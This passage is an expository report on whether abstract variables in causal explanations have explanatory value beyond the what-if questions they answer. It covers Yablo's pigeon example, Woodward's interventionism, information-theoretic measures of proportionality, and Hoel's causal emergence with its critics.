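# Do abstract variables explain anything beyond the what-if questions they answer?

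## What does it mean for an abstract variable to explain?

Explanatory abstraction means explaining an outcome with a description that omits much of the detail of what happened. An ecologist may explain a small rabbit population by citing the large number of foxes in the previous season, without saying where each fox hunted or which rabbits it caught. Similarly, economists cite a rise in interest rates, and psychologists cite a person's anger. Each case also has a finer description, in principle down to the level of physics, yet people commonly accept the coarse one as a good explanation and sometimes as the better one.

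Hardly anyone doubts that coarse descriptions are convenient. It is harder to show that they can also be better explanations, and philosophers of science disagree about why they would be. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2014) compares justifying this claim to finding the Holy Grail, because philosophers have long tried without success.

### The pigeon and its target

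Much of the debate turns on one small example. Stephen Yablo introduced it in "Mental Causation" (1992), an article about how a mental state can cause behaviour when a more specific physical state underlies it. A pigeon has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red, and at no other colour. On some occasion the target is scarlet, and the pigeon pecks. Two explanations suggest themselves:

1. The pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet.
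2. The pigeon pecked because the target was red.

Both explanations cite a true fact about the target. In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, Blanchard (2020) reports the usual reaction that "red" explains the pecking better because the exact shade is irrelevant. We need to account for that reaction. Philosophers call the outcome (here the pecking) the explanandum and the facts that explain it the explanans, so the two explanations share an explanandum but differ in their explanans.

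### Variables, interventions and what-if questions

To say exactly how the two differ, we need a theory of what a causal explanation has to do. Most participants in this debate either hold or argue against interventionism, a theory developed mainly by James Woodward. On this theory, a cause is something we could, at least in principle, manipulate to change the effect, and an explanation shows how changing the causes would change the outcome.

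Interventionists state causal claims in terms of variables. A variable is anything that can be in at least two states, which are its values. Let *Red* be 1 if the target is red and 0 otherwise, and let *Peck* be 1 if the pigeon pecks and 0 if not. On the occasion in question, both equal 1. The numbers are only labels, but the choice of variable matters because it fixes the alternatives as well as the actual state. "The target was scarlet" gives one value without stating the others, and much will depend on which alternatives we choose.

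An intervention is a change that sets one variable to a value independently of its usual causes and affects the outcome only through that variable. Suppose the experimenter tends to show red targets just before feeding time, when the pigeon is restless. A record of past trials would then mix the effect of colour with the effect of hunger. Choosing the colour by coin toss would remove the link between them. The intervention must also not affect the pecking by another route, such as a noise that the apparatus makes only when it brings up a green card. And it must change only the one variable. Blanchard imagines an intervention that turns both the target and the Golden Gate Bridge some colour other than red. The pecking would stop, but it does not follow that the colour of the bridge made any difference to the pigeon. Nobody has to be able to carry out the intervention, as long as there is a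 fact about what would happen under it.

A what-if question, which Woodward calls a "what-if-things-had-been-different question", asks how the outcome would have differed if an intervention had changed some factor. For example, would the pigeon have pecked if the target had been green? In *Explanatory Autonomy*, Woodward (2018) holds that an explanation answers such a question only if a reader can get the answer from it. The laws of physics may settle in principle how share prices would have moved if interest rates had been lower, but on his view physics does not explain share prices until somebody shows how they depend on interest rates.

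With these pieces in place, Woodward's minimal condition for a causal explanation is short. As Blanchard states it, an explanation of why a variable *Y* had the value *y* needs

- a true statement that some other variable *X* had the value *x*, and
- a causal claim *Y* = *f*(*X*) that correctly describes the values *Y* would have had under interventions on *X*, and from which it correctly follows that for at least one alternative value *x′*, *Y* would not have been *y*.

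The explanation by redness becomes "*Red* = 1, and *Peck* = *Red*". The equation implies that *Peck* would have been 0 if an intervention had set *Red* to 0. This is true because the pigeon ignores targets of other colours, so the explanation passes.

The minimal condition excludes irrelevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* cites Wesley Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills and fails to become pregnant. He would not have become pregnant without the pills either, so they don't explain the outcome. But an explanation meets the condition if just one alternative value of its variable would change the outcome, so almost any event has a great many explanations that meet it. The dispute about abstraction is over which of these explanations is better, which the condition was not meant to settle.

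This simple form of the theory misses some causes. If two people vote for a measure that needs only one vote, each vote is a cause of its passing, although changing either vote alone would not have changed the result. Interventionists have more elaborate definitions of causation for such cases. The pigeon example doesn't need them, since the colour of the target is the only cause involved, and the simple form is enough for causal explanations of single events like this one. Whether some explanations are not causal at all is a separate question.

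### What makes one explanation more abstract than another

Blanchard defines explanation A as more abstract than explanation B when B's explanans entails A's but A's does not entail B's. For example, an explanation that cites a target's being red is more abstract than one that cites its being scarlet, because a scarlet target must be red but a red target need not be scarlet.

Because the test is purely logical, it distinguishes abstraction from brevity and vagueness. "The target was scarlet or crimson" is more abstract than "the target was scarlet", even though it is longer. "The car was going faster than 30 miles per hour" is coarse but not vague.

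The test also leaves many pairs of explanations unranked. Franklin-Hall describes a car crash that either a dry road or a calm driver would have prevented. All four combinations of road and mood are possible, so neither the wet road nor the driver's anger entails the other. The two explanations cite different features, and neither is an abstraction from the other. By contrast, "the car took the bend at more than 30 miles per hour" describes the same feature as "the car took the bend at 50 miles per hour", but more coarsely.

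Franklin-Hall distinguishes two ways of leaving out detail and gives each its own axis. An explanation moves toward the coarse end of the coarse–fine axis when it replaces a variable with another whose values each group together several values of the first, as with the two descriptions of the car's speed. It moves toward the macro end of the macro–micro axis when it omits the mechanism between cause and effect. Her example is a car that accelerates when the driver presses the pedal. A micro explanation describes the pedal, the states of the engine's parts and the causal connections among them. The macro explanation treats the engine as a black box and connects pedal to acceleration directly. Blanchard's test does not by itself distinguish these two kinds of omission, since a full account of pedal and engine also entails that the driver pressed the pedal.

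In the pigeon's case, moving from "scarlet" to "red" is a step along the coarse–fine axis. Leaving out the nerve pathway from the eye to the brain's visual areas, and from there to the peck, is a step along the macro–micro axis. The ecologist's explanation involves both kinds of step. The number of foxes groups together many ways the foxes could have spread over the land, and the explanation leaves out the individual hunts.

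An explanation that omits a mechanism answers fewer what-if questions. Somebody who knows the nerve pathway can work out what would have happened if a lesion had interrupted it, but somebody who knows only that *Peck* = *Red* cannot. Franklin-Hall takes it to be uncontroversial that the micro explanation does better in such comparisons on the interventionist measure. Grouping a variable's values, by contrast, need not lose any answers about the outcome. The coarse–fine axis therefore lets us ask cleanly whether abstraction has any value of its own, so this report uses "abstract variable" (or "coarse variable") to mean a variable whose values each group together several values of a more detailed variable.

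### What abstraction might be good for

On the derivative view, abstraction has explanatory value only through the what-if answers that an explanation gives. If "red" explains the pecking better than "scarlet", that is because it lets a person answer more questions about the pecking, or answer them more accurately. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (2023) states the measure behind this view, on which one generalization has more explanatory power than another if people can use it to answer a wider range of what-if questions. The article adopts this measure as clear and widely held, but grants that there are others.

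On the independent-value view, abstraction can make an explanation better even when it doesn't answer any more what-if questions. Defenders of this view disagree about where the extra value comes from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brad Weslake attributes it to generality, holding that an explanation can be deeper because it would apply to more possible systems, including ones that the laws of physics rule out. Michael Strevens makes abstraction part of what an explanation is. He starts with a detailed causal derivation of the outcome, then removes or weakens every premise as far as he can while the outcome still follows. The explanation is what remains. Strevens therefore defines relevance by what the derivation requires, whereas Woodward defines it by what would happen if things were changed.

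The economy view holds that abstraction is valuable because it answers enough what-if questions with less effort or information. Woodward remarks that virtually everyone accepts that the limits of human knowledge and calculation are a reason to use high-level explanations. The economy view goes further by treating this saving as the only source of abstraction's value, so a being with unlimited memory and time would have no use for abstraction.

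The derivative view and the economy view are compatible. What-if answers could determine how good an explanation is, and economy could determine which of several equally good explanations to use. The independent-value view conflicts with this combination because it holds that abstract variables have explanatory value that comes from neither what-if answers nor economy.

### Two explanations with the same answers

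We could separate these positions by comparing two explanations that support exactly the same what-if answers about the outcome and differ only in abstraction. "Scarlet" and "red" are not such a pair, though they look like one, because "the target was scarlet" does not specify what color the target would otherwise have been.

The natural way to fill the gap is with "any other colour". The variable then has the values *scarlet* and *not scarlet*, and the pigeon pecks only when the target is scarlet. This gives the wrong answer for a crimson target, which the pigeon would also have pecked. On Woodward's more charitable reading, the explanation means only that *some* change away from scarlet would have stopped the pecking. That is true, but it leaves out the other shades of red. Franklin-Hall instead fills the gap with one particular colour that the pigeon does not respond to, contrasting scarlet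 with cyan. Her version contains no false claim and meets the minimal condition, but it gives no answer for any third colour.

Explaining the pecking by the target's redness does better than all of these. Blanchard uses scarlet and cyan to show why. Turning the target cyan necessarily makes it a colour other than red, so anyone who knows that *Peck* = *Red* knows that cyan would have prevented the pecking. They also know that every other non-red colour would have prevented it, and that changing to another shade of red would not have. The derivative view therefore predicts the preference for "red", so this preference is no evidence that abstraction adds anything further.

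The comparison needs a detailed explanation with nothing missing. Blanchard constructs one using a variable with a separate value for every shade, and specifies the pigeon's response to each. The table shows this explanation alongside the others.

| Explanation of the pecking | Values of the cause variable | If cyan | If crimson | If green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet, not another colour | scarlet; any other colour | no peck | no peck (false) | no peck |
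| Scarlet, not cyan | scarlet; cyan | no peck | no answer | no answer |
| Red | red; any other colour | no peck | peck | no peck |
| Full list of shades | one value for each shade | no peck | peck | no peck |

The last two rows would agree whatever colours we chose. The response *r*(*s*) is 1 if the shade *s* is red and 0 if it is not. The list pairs every shade *s* with *r*(*s*), and adds that the actual shade was scarlet. If we ask "would the pigeon have pecked if the shade had been *s*?", the list therefore gives the answer *r*(*s*). The coarse explanation gives the same answer, because *Peck* = *Red* and *r*(*s*) is 1 exactly when *s* is red. The two also agree on what would have happened if the target had not been red, since it would then have had some particular non-red shade, and the list has "no peck" beside every one of those. Yet "scarlet" entails "red" and not the reverse, so by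 Blanchard's test the explanation by redness is still the more abstract one.

The equivalence assumes that the reader knows which shades are reds and that the list is complete. The first assumption is harmless in an example with numbers. Blanchard imagines that Suzy throws a rock at a window at 3.8 metres per second, and that any speed above 3 would have broken it. One explanation gives the exact speed and the result for every possible speed. The other says only that the rock was faster than 3 metres per second. From the second explanation, the reader can work out the result for every speed with simple arithmetic.

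A fair test must also exclude what-if questions about relative changes, such as whether the pigeon would have pecked if the target had been two steps nearer to orange on a colour chart. Someone who knows that the target was scarlet can work this out, but someone who knows only that it was red may not be able to. Interventions in Woodward's sense set a variable to a definite value, so the questions should name the new shade. With that restriction, the two explanations answer the what-if questions equally well.

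Taken strictly, the derivative view then implies that neither explanation is better. Woodward did not always accept this. His earlier formulation of proportionality required a cause to be specific enough for its effect and no more. This counted against explanations with distinctions that make no difference to the outcome, so it favoured "red" over the list. According to Blanchard, Woodward has since dropped the requirement to avoid such distinctions and now sees no deep reason to prefer either explanation. Blanchard is not entirely convinced that Woodward should have dropped it, but leaves the question open because his own argument does not depend on it.

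On the economy view, "red" is the better choice because one short equation replaces an enormous table, while on the independent-value view it is the better explanation even apart from that saving. A reader's sense that the list is clumsy doesn't show which view is right, because the list would seem clumsy even if only economy mattered. To separate the views, we have to imagine someone who takes in a thousand entries as easily as a single equation. A defender of independent value will say that this person still gains from the word "red" a grasp of what all the shades that make the pigeon peck have in common. A defender of the economy view will reply that the person could see this from the list.

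## Does a more detailed variable always answer at least as many what-if questions?

We can answer the same what-if questions about the pigeon with the single word "red" as with the full list of shades. For one fixed outcome, a coarse variable can never answer more what-if questions than the detailed variable beneath it, and many coarse variables answer fewer. Some critics of interventionism have inferred that interventionists must rank explanations from fundamental physics above all others. Their argument builds on an interventionist account of why some explanations are deeper than others.

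### Depth as a range of what-if answers

"The car accelerated because Mary pressed the pedal" explains something, but Newton's explanation of the tides is much deeper. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, attribute such differences in depth to the generalization that links the causes to the outcome. Their explanations have the form that Woodward's minimal condition requires, except that the generalization *Y* = *g*(*X*₁, …, *Xₙ*) can mention several causes. The generalization is invariant under an intervention that changes one of the *X*s if it still gives the right value of *Y* afterward. It explains the outcome if it is invariant under at least one intervention that changes the outcome, and the wider the range of such interventions, the deeper the explanation.

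Their main example is a plant whose height *Y* depends on the water *X*₁ and the fertilizer *X*₂ that it receives:

*Y* = *a*₁*X*₁ + *a*₂*X*₂ + *U*

Here *U* stands for unknown sources of error. The equation explains the plant's height as long as it correctly predicts, over some range, how much taller the plant would have grown with more water or fertilizer, even though it isn't a law of nature. A physiological theory of plant growth would explain the height more deeply, because it would still hold in conditions where height no longer follows the linear equation.

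The relevant kind of generality concerns other possible states of the same system, whereas older accounts of explanation measured generality by how many different systems a generalization covers. Hitchcock and Woodward imagine two neural circuits, one found in animals from snails to humans and the other in a single species of snail. If the equations for the two circuits hold under the same interventions, they provide equally deep explanations, regardless of how many animals have each circuit.

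Hitchcock and Woodward list seven ways in which one generalization can be more invariant than another. For example, it can give more accurate values, hold over a wider range, or hold under more ways of bringing about the same value. The plant equation includes only the total amount of water, but a gardener who pours most of it on the plant on the last day of the season will not get the same height as one who spreads it over the summer. Total water is too coarse a variable for the equation to hold in both cases. Replacing it with a separate variable for each week's water would help.

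A generalization can also gain depth by including a variable that another leaves in the background. Galileo's law of free fall relates an object's fall time to the height it falls from, and it works only near the surface of the Earth. Newton's laws include the mass and radius of the planet, so we can also use them to calculate how long the fall would have taken on Mars. Hitchcock and Woodward think this may be the most fundamental way of deepening an explanation, since it shows more of what the outcome depends on.

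### The argument that physics always wins

Both of these improvements add detail. Franklin-Hall and Weslake conclude that, if we set aside the limits of human knowledge and calculation, the lowest level always scores highest on the interventionist measure of depth. Weslake assumes a form of physicalism on which nothing can differ at a higher level unless something differs physically. If so, every what-if question about a coarse variable corresponds to a question about the physical detail, and a complete physics would contain the answer.

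Describing a mechanism in detail also answers questions about what happens when part of it fails, as with the lesion in the pigeon's nerve pathway. For this reason, Franklin-Hall and Weslake think that the coarse explanation also gains no advantage from stability, the degree to which a causal relation continues to hold when background conditions change. A complete theory of the mechanism implies whether the coarse relation survives a change and, if it doesn't, what happens instead. Franklin-Hall writes that high-level explanations are "uniformly impoverished" by the interventionist's standard.

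The argument compares an actual coarse explanation with an ideal detailed one. On Woodward's view, the ideal one explains nothing until somebody produces it. Real detailed theories can also be less accurate than coarse ones within the coarse theory's own domain. Hitchcock and Woodward note that a deeper theory of plant growth might not exactly reproduce the simple equation, even where that equation works well. In economics, they contrast older descriptive studies of institutions, which were often accurate but shallow, with the modern theory of industrial organization, which explains more but leaves out details of particular firms. To isolate what detail contributes, we have to assume that the detailed explanation is complete, correct and available.

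### Why grouping values cannot add an answer

Under that assumption, a short proof establishes most of what the critics claim. Let *D* be a detailed variable and *E* the outcome. Let *A* be a coarse variable whose value depends only on *D*, so that *A* = *g*(*D*) for some function *g*. In the pigeon's case, *D* is the exact shade, and *g* sorts the shades into red and not red. Suppose the coarse explanation, *E* = *f*(*A*), is correct. The matching detailed explanation is *E* = *h*(*D*), where *h*(*d*) = *f*(*g*(*d*)) for every value *d*.

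An intervention that sets *A* to *a* must give *D* some value *d* for which *g*(*d*) = *a*. For any such *d*, the detailed explanation implies that *E* would have been *h*(*d*) = *f*(*g*(*d*)) = *f*(*a*). Anyone who has the detailed explanation and knows how *g* groups the values of *D* can therefore recover every answer that the coarse explanation gives. The reverse also holds in this case, because anyone who knows *g* and *f* can calculate *h*.

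The coarse variable can't answer some what-if questions when the outcome depends on differences within a group. Two values *d*₁ and *d*₂ then both count as *a* but lead to different outcomes, so "what if *A* had been *a*?" has no single answer. For example, the plant's total water is the same whether it gets twenty litres spread over the summer or twenty litres on the last day, but its height differs.

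The result ranks two variables only if one is a function of the other. It therefore does not directly rank "red or not" against "scarlet or not", since a target that is not scarlet may or may not be red, and a red target may or may not be scarlet. The full list of shades is at least as good as either.

A similar result holds when causes only make their effects more or less probable. It uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If an outcome has possible values with probabilities *p*ᵢ, its entropy is *H*(*E*) = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, which comes to 1 bit for a fair coin. The mutual information *I*(*C*;*E*) between a cause and an outcome is the average amount by which learning the value of *C* reduces the uncertainty about *E*. Suppose that an experimenter sets *D* at random, with fixed probabilities. Then

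*I*(*D*;*E*) = *I*(*A*;*E*) + *I*(*D*;*E*|*A*)

The last term is the information the detail adds for someone who already knows the coarse value. It is never negative, so *I*(*D*;*E*) ≥ *I*(*A*;*E*).

Suppose somebody has to bet on the outcome, or choose a treatment whose success depends on it. If they learn *D*, they can work out *A* and do whatever they would have done on learning *A* alone, so the extra detail cannot lower their best expected payoff. In 1967, I. J. Good gave a general argument of this kind for looking at any free evidence before deciding. The statistician David Blackwell had proved a stronger theorem in the early 1950s. It says that one experiment is at least as useful as another to every decision-maker if and only if somebody could simulate the second experiment's results from those of the first, without looking at the facts again. Both arguments assume that getting and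 using the information takes no money, time or effort, an assumption the economy view drops.

To check this with the pigeon, suppose its target has ten equally likely shades, four of them red. The pigeon pecks with probability 0.4, so the uncertainty about pecking is 0.971 bits. Learning either the exact shade or whether the target is red removes all of it. Learning whether the target is scarlet removes only 0.144 bits, because a target that is not scarlet still has a one-in-three chance of being red. Somebody betting on whether the pigeon will peck can win every time if they know the shade or whether the target is red, 70% of the time if they know only whether it is scarlet, and 60% of the time if they know nothing about its color.

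### Information measures of a good cause

These quantities let us separate two things that people may have in mind when they say that "red" fits the pecking better than the list does. In *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*, Alexander Gebharter and Markus Eronen define

- the specificity of the cause as *I*(*C*;*E*) / *H*(*E*), the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that learning the cause's value removes, and
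- proportionality as *I*(*C*;*E*) / *H*(*C*,*E*), where *H*(*C*,*E*) is the uncertainty about cause and outcome together.

They calculate the information from interventions on the cause, so that a common cause of *C* and *E* cannot inflate it. Proportionality reaches 1 only when each value of the cause goes with exactly one value of the outcome and the reverse. Applied to the ten shades, the two measures give these results:

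| Cause variable | Information about pecking | Specificity of the cause | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact shade | 0.971 bits | 1 | 0.29 |
| Red or not | 0.971 bits | 1 | 1 |
| Scarlet or not | 0.144 bits | 0.15 | 0.11 |

"Red" scores higher than the list of shades on proportionality but only the same on specificity. The list scores low on proportionality because someone who learns that the pigeon pecked still cannot tell which red it saw. What-if questions are about the outcome rather than the cause, so Gebharter and Eronen argue that specificity is the relevant measure for anyone who judges explanations by their what-if answers. By the inequality above, a coarse cause can never be more specific than the underlying detailed cause.

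The two measures can even rank variables differently. In one of their examples, a detailed cause has four equally likely states, which a coarse cause groups into two pairs. The outcome has a probability of 50% under one state in the first pair and 80% under the other, and 20% under both states in the second pair. The coarse cause has higher proportionality, 0.085 against 0.069. But its specificity is lower, 0.158 against 0.195, because someone who knows only the pair has to replace the 50% and 80% with their average, 65%.

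### When the coarse variable ties

The coarse variable ties with the detailed one when the extra term *I*(*D*;*E*|*A*) is zero. If every value of *D* has some probability, this happens exactly when the detail makes no further difference to the outcome once the coarse value is fixed. Woodward calls this relation conditional irrelevance and defines it in terms of interventions. Detailed variables are irrelevant to an outcome *E*, conditional on some coarse variables, if

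- some interventions on the coarse variables would change *E*,
- some interventions on the detailed variables would change *E*, and
- while the coarse variables stay fixed at any given values, further interventions on the detailed variables that are compatible with those values would not change *E*.

Woodward's example is a gas. The positions and momenta of its molecules matter to its pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder. But if we hold the temperature and volume fixed, almost any rearrangement of the molecules leaves the pressure unchanged. The exceptions include one in which all the molecules fly in parallel and never touch one of the walls. Woodward says the molecular details are then irrelevant for all microscopic states except a set of measure zero, meaning a set whose share of the space of possible states is zero. For the gas's thermodynamic behaviour, a few variables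 can therefore stand in for an enormous number.

Philosophers have often defended high-level explanation by appealing to multiple realizability, the fact that different detailed states can underlie the same coarse state. Conditional irrelevance is a much stronger condition, because it requires that *all* the detailed states that share a coarse value lead to the same outcome. "Not scarlet" is multiply realizable, since a target can be crimson or green without being scarlet. But the pigeon pecks at crimson and ignores green, so the exact shade still matters among targets that aren't scarlet. The plant's total water fails conditional irrelevance for the same reason.

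Whether the condition holds also depends on the outcome. In *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, Robertson (2021) considers a window that breaks if a rock of more than 5 kilograms hits it. Once we know the rock was over the threshold, its exact mass is irrelevant to whether the window broke, though it may still be relevant to exactly how the window broke.

Robertson states the condition in terms of probabilities. Given the coarse state, adding the detailed state should leave the probability of the outcome exactly or approximately the same. One of her examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Some patterns of cells, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid. To predict where a glider will be later, we usually need only its present position and the law that gliders obey. But sometimes debris lies in the glider's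 path and destroys it. The usual prediction then fails, even though the glider starts in the same position as it would in a grid without debris. Robertson calls such exceptions deviant microstates, a term from statistical mechanics.

We can exclude the exceptions by adding a background condition, such as that the glider's path is clear. The irrelevance then becomes exact, but only because the coarse description now includes some of the detail it had left out. Robertson accepts that higher-level facts are only partially independent in this way. She also thinks that this independence is a feature of particular facts, not of whole sciences. Evolutionary biology can explain without quantum mechanics why European robins migrate, but describing the mechanism by which they navigate requires quantum mechanics.

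Strict conditional irrelevance fails easily. Gebharter and Eronen point out that it fails if a mental state leads to another with probability 0.7 when one brain state underlies it and 0.69 when a different one does, and they expect such small differences to be very common. Ignoring such differences may lose just as little information. Suppose our pigeon pecks at three of the reds every time but at the fourth only nine times in ten. The exact shade now carries 0.918 bits of information about pecking and "red or not" carries 0.897, so the exact shade is strictly more informative, but only by about 2%.

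Woodward allows for such cases too. The irrelevance may hold for almost all detailed states, or only for those likely to occur. If it fails badly, he thinks we should add the missing detail. He finds it plausible, for example, that facts about the nervous system matter to many psychological phenomena even when we hold the psychological variables fixed. In that case, an explanation that combines both kinds of variable is better than a purely psychological one.

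Woodward also uses conditional irrelevance to answer the charge that high-level explanations are uniformly impoverished. He agrees with Weslake that a complete physics would answer every what-if question about a gas. But it would also show that most of the molecular detail makes no difference to the gas's pressure once we fix the other large-scale variables. In a different world, it might have shown that every detail matters. Woodward cites the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who say that in such a world we would have to model quarks to model a bulldozer. We don't have to, and this is a fact about nature that would hold even if we could calculate without limit.

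Woodward concludes that when conditional irrelevance holds, the coarse explanation is "no worse" than the detailed one, even if somebody could construct the detailed one. He does not claim that it is better, and he doubts that a theory of explanation should have to show that it is. He has no strong intuition about whether economics would explain financial markets better than particle physics if we had both explanations, and he asks why anyone should trust such an intuition. A defender of the independent-value view needs a stronger conclusion, because a tie permits us to use the coarse variable but gives us no reason to prefer it.

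### Can a coarse description carry more causal information?

In *When the map is better than the territory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2016) argues that a coarse description of a system can contain more causal information than a complete description of its detailed states. He calls this causal emergence, and it seems to contradict the inequality. His measure, effective information, is the mutual information between the state a system is put in and the state that follows, when the system is put into each of its states equally often.

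His first example has eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves to one of those seven at random, with probability 1/7 each. From the eighth, it always stays there. If we set the system to each of the eight states equally often, each is also equally likely to come next, so the uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Knowing the starting state leaves an average uncertainty of 7/8 × log₂ 7 ≈ 2.46 bits. The effective information is the difference, about 0.54 bits.

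Suppose we now group the first seven states together. The system always stays in the group it starts in, so the starting group determines the next group. If we set the two groups equally often, the effective information is therefore 1 bit. Hoel concludes that nearly half a bit of causal information has emerged at the coarse level.

But the experiment has changed as well as the description. Setting each of eight states equally often puts the system into the large group seven times out of eight, while setting the groups equally often puts it there only half the time. We can work out what each description gives under each experiment, spreading the interventions on the large group evenly over its seven states, as Hoel does:

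| How often the experimenter sets each state | Eight states | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight states equally often | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Each of the two groups equally often | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Within each row, the two descriptions have the same figure, because knowing the exact state within the large group doesn't help predict where the system will go. Hoel's comparison takes the eight-state figure from the first row and the two-group figure from the second, so the whole gain comes from the choice of interventions. Likewise, if the experimenter shows the pigeon red targets half the time instead of four times in ten, "red or not" carries 1 bit about pecking, and so does the exact shade.

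Hoel uses equal frequencies so that the measure doesn't depend on how often each state occurs in nature, and he compares them to the random assignment of treatments in a clinical trial. He also connects causal emergence to channel capacity, the most information a communication channel can carry when the sender uses its inputs in the best proportions. On this analogy, a coarse description works like a code that uses the channel well. Grouping the seven similar states does suggest a more informative experiment, but anyone with the detailed description can run the same experiment. The detailed description's capacity is never lower than the coarse one's, because every mixture of interventions on the groups is also a mixture of interventions on the states.

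Other objections concern the meaning of an intervention on a group. Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, argue that Hoel's method produces coarse variables on which interventions are significantly ambiguous. A system with three states shows how this can happen:

- From state 1, the system moves to state 1 or state 2 with probability 0.5 each.
- From state 2, it moves to state 1 or state 2 with probability 0.4 each and to state 3 with probability 0.2.
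- From state 3, it never leaves.

The effective information is 0.730 bits for the three states and 0.758 bits if we group states 1 and 2, so the grouping scores higher on Hoel's measure. But the system never goes directly from state 1 to state 3, while it goes there from state 2 one time in five. The probability of state 3 after an intervention that puts the system into the group therefore depends on which of the two states the intervention produces. Hoel's method gives the average, 10%, which is wrong for both states. And if we use the same interventions for both descriptions, setting each of the three states equally often, the grouping carries only 0.658 bits, less than the 0.730 bits of the detailed description.

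One could read the average as describing an investigator who does not know which detailed state an intervention will produce, a reading Joe Dewhurst has examined in his work on causal emergence. The extra information would then depend partly on the investigator's ignorance. Eberhardt and Lee add that Hoel's account can give different coarse descriptions depending on whether we choose the best grouping before or after looking two time steps ahead, when the order should not matter.

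Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, acknowledges the criticism of uniform interventions and replaces effective information with a theory built on two simpler quantities. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability of the effect given that cause. Its necessity is 1 minus the probability of the effect when another state of the system replaces the cause. To score a description, he averages each quantity over the system's transitions, adds the two averages and subtracts 1. He still gives the states of each description equal weight. He defends this as a choice about which alternatives to consider, arguing that observed frequencies are the wrong basis for a causal analysis.

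On this new measure the eight-state system scores 1/7 and the two-group description scores 1. This time the gain does not depend on how often we set the two groups, because each group is always fully sufficient and fully necessary for its own continuation. Part of the gain arises because the detailed score is for predicting which of the eight states comes next, while the coarse score is for predicting only which group comes next. If we use the exact starting state to predict the next group, the score rises from 1/7 to 1/4.

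The remaining difference, between 1/4 and 1, comes entirely from necessity. If the system starts in state 3, it is guaranteed to stay in the large group, but any of the other six states in that group would have guaranteed this too, so state 3 was hardly necessary. Hoel similarly says that the exact arrangement of the air molecules in a room is a poor answer to what caused the thermostat to read 20 °C, since many other arrangements would have given the same reading. The eight-state description already shows that the other six states would have had the same result. It scores lower because it includes distinctions that make no difference to the next group, but it still answers every what-if question about that group.

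## Can the what-if standard itself favour a moderately abstract variable?

A coarse variable can at best tie with the detailed one beneath it in how many what-if questions it answers, so counting those answers doesn't by itself explain why people prefer "red" to a full account of the shade. The preference for abstraction has a limit, because nobody is satisfied to hear that the pigeon pecked because something set it off. The philosopher Brian Weatherson uses the term "Goldilocks problem" for the question of what makes an explanation neither too detailed nor too abstract. Interventionists have mostly answered with proportionality, the requirement that a cause be described with enough detail for its effect and no more. They have had to reformulate this requirement several times.

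### Enough detail and no more

Yablo's original test compares a property with more general and more specific versions of itself. Philosophers call red a determinable of scarlet, and scarlet a determinate of red. As Woodward reports the test, a property *C* is proportional to an effect *E* if

- for every determinable *C\** of *C*, *E* would not have happened if *C\** had been present without *C*, and
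- for every determinate *C′* of *C*, *E* would still have happened if *C* had been present without *C′*.

Redness meets the what-if standard because the pigeon would have pecked at a red target that wasn't scarlet, but not at a coloured target that wasn't red. Scarlet is therefore too specific, and being coloured is too general.

Philosophers disagree about what follows when a cause fails such a test. According to the survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, some think the causal claim is then false, some think it is less explanatory, and some think it is only an odd thing to say in conversation. Vaassen (2022), in *Halfway Proportionality*, argues that both sides exaggerate, those who think causes must be proportional and those who reject the principle altogether. Woodward thinks proportionality affects how explanatory a claim is, and that it comes in degrees. On his view, scarlet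 can be a cause of the pecking and still explain it poorly.

In 2010 Woodward restated the idea in terms of variables. Under his condition (P), the dependence between cause and effect should come close to an ideal on which the explanation

- (a) gives accurate information about the conditions under which the effect would have been different, and
- (b) gives only such information, so that the cause variable has no alternative values that leave the effect unchanged.

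Franklin-Hall summarises this as a one-to-one match between values of the cause and values of the effect. "Scarlet or not scarlet" violates (a), because it implies that a crimson target would have stopped the pecking. The full list of shades satisfies (a) but violates (b), because scarlet and crimson are separate values with the same result. "Red or not" satisfies both. So (P) appears to pick out the moderately abstract variable using only facts about what would happen under interventions.

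### Two counterexamples

Franklin-Hall's variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan, also satisfies (P). The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the variable's values match the outcomes one-to-one. She gives a similar example without colour, in which a pigeon pecks when someone places a weight of at least 20 grams on its back. If the actual weight is 30 grams, "30 grams rather than 10" matches the pecking one-to-one, just as "at least 20 grams rather than less" does.

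We can construct such a variable for any outcome that interventionists can explain. We take the actual state of the cause, described in as much detail as we like, and add one equally detailed state that would have changed the outcome. Such a state must exist, because otherwise the outcome would not depend on the cause. (P) therefore gives no reason to prefer a coarse variable to a detailed one.

Clause (b) has a different problem. In *Against proportionality* (2012), Sober and Shapiro consider two numerical variables, *X* and *Y*, related so that *Y* is 6 both when *X* is 3 and when *X* is 22, as in *Y* = (*X* − 3)(*X* − 22) + 6. If *X* is in fact 3, clause (b) implies that "*Y* is 6 because *X* is 3" is a worse explanation than "*Y* is 6 because *X* is either 3 or 22", which is hard to believe. Woodward accepts the objection and says it is misguided to rate a causal claim lower merely because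 two values of the cause have the same effect.

This example has the same structure as the choice between the list of shades and "red". Anyone who knows the function can work out what *Y* would have been for any other value of *X*, whether they know that *X* is 3 or only that it is 3 or 22. Yet grouping the reds looks like an improvement, while grouping 3 with 22 looks pointless. Clause (b) applies equally to both groupings, so it can't explain why "red" is attractive.

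### The lumped variable

To exclude "scarlet or cyan", Franklin-Hall considers requiring exhaustivity, which means that the values of the cause variable must together cover all the circumstances that could bring about the outcome or its absence. "Red or not" covers every colour, so it beats "scarlet or cyan". She suspects that defenders of proportionality already had this requirement in mind, since Woodward complained that "scarlet" leaves out much of the range of conditions under which the pigeon pecks.

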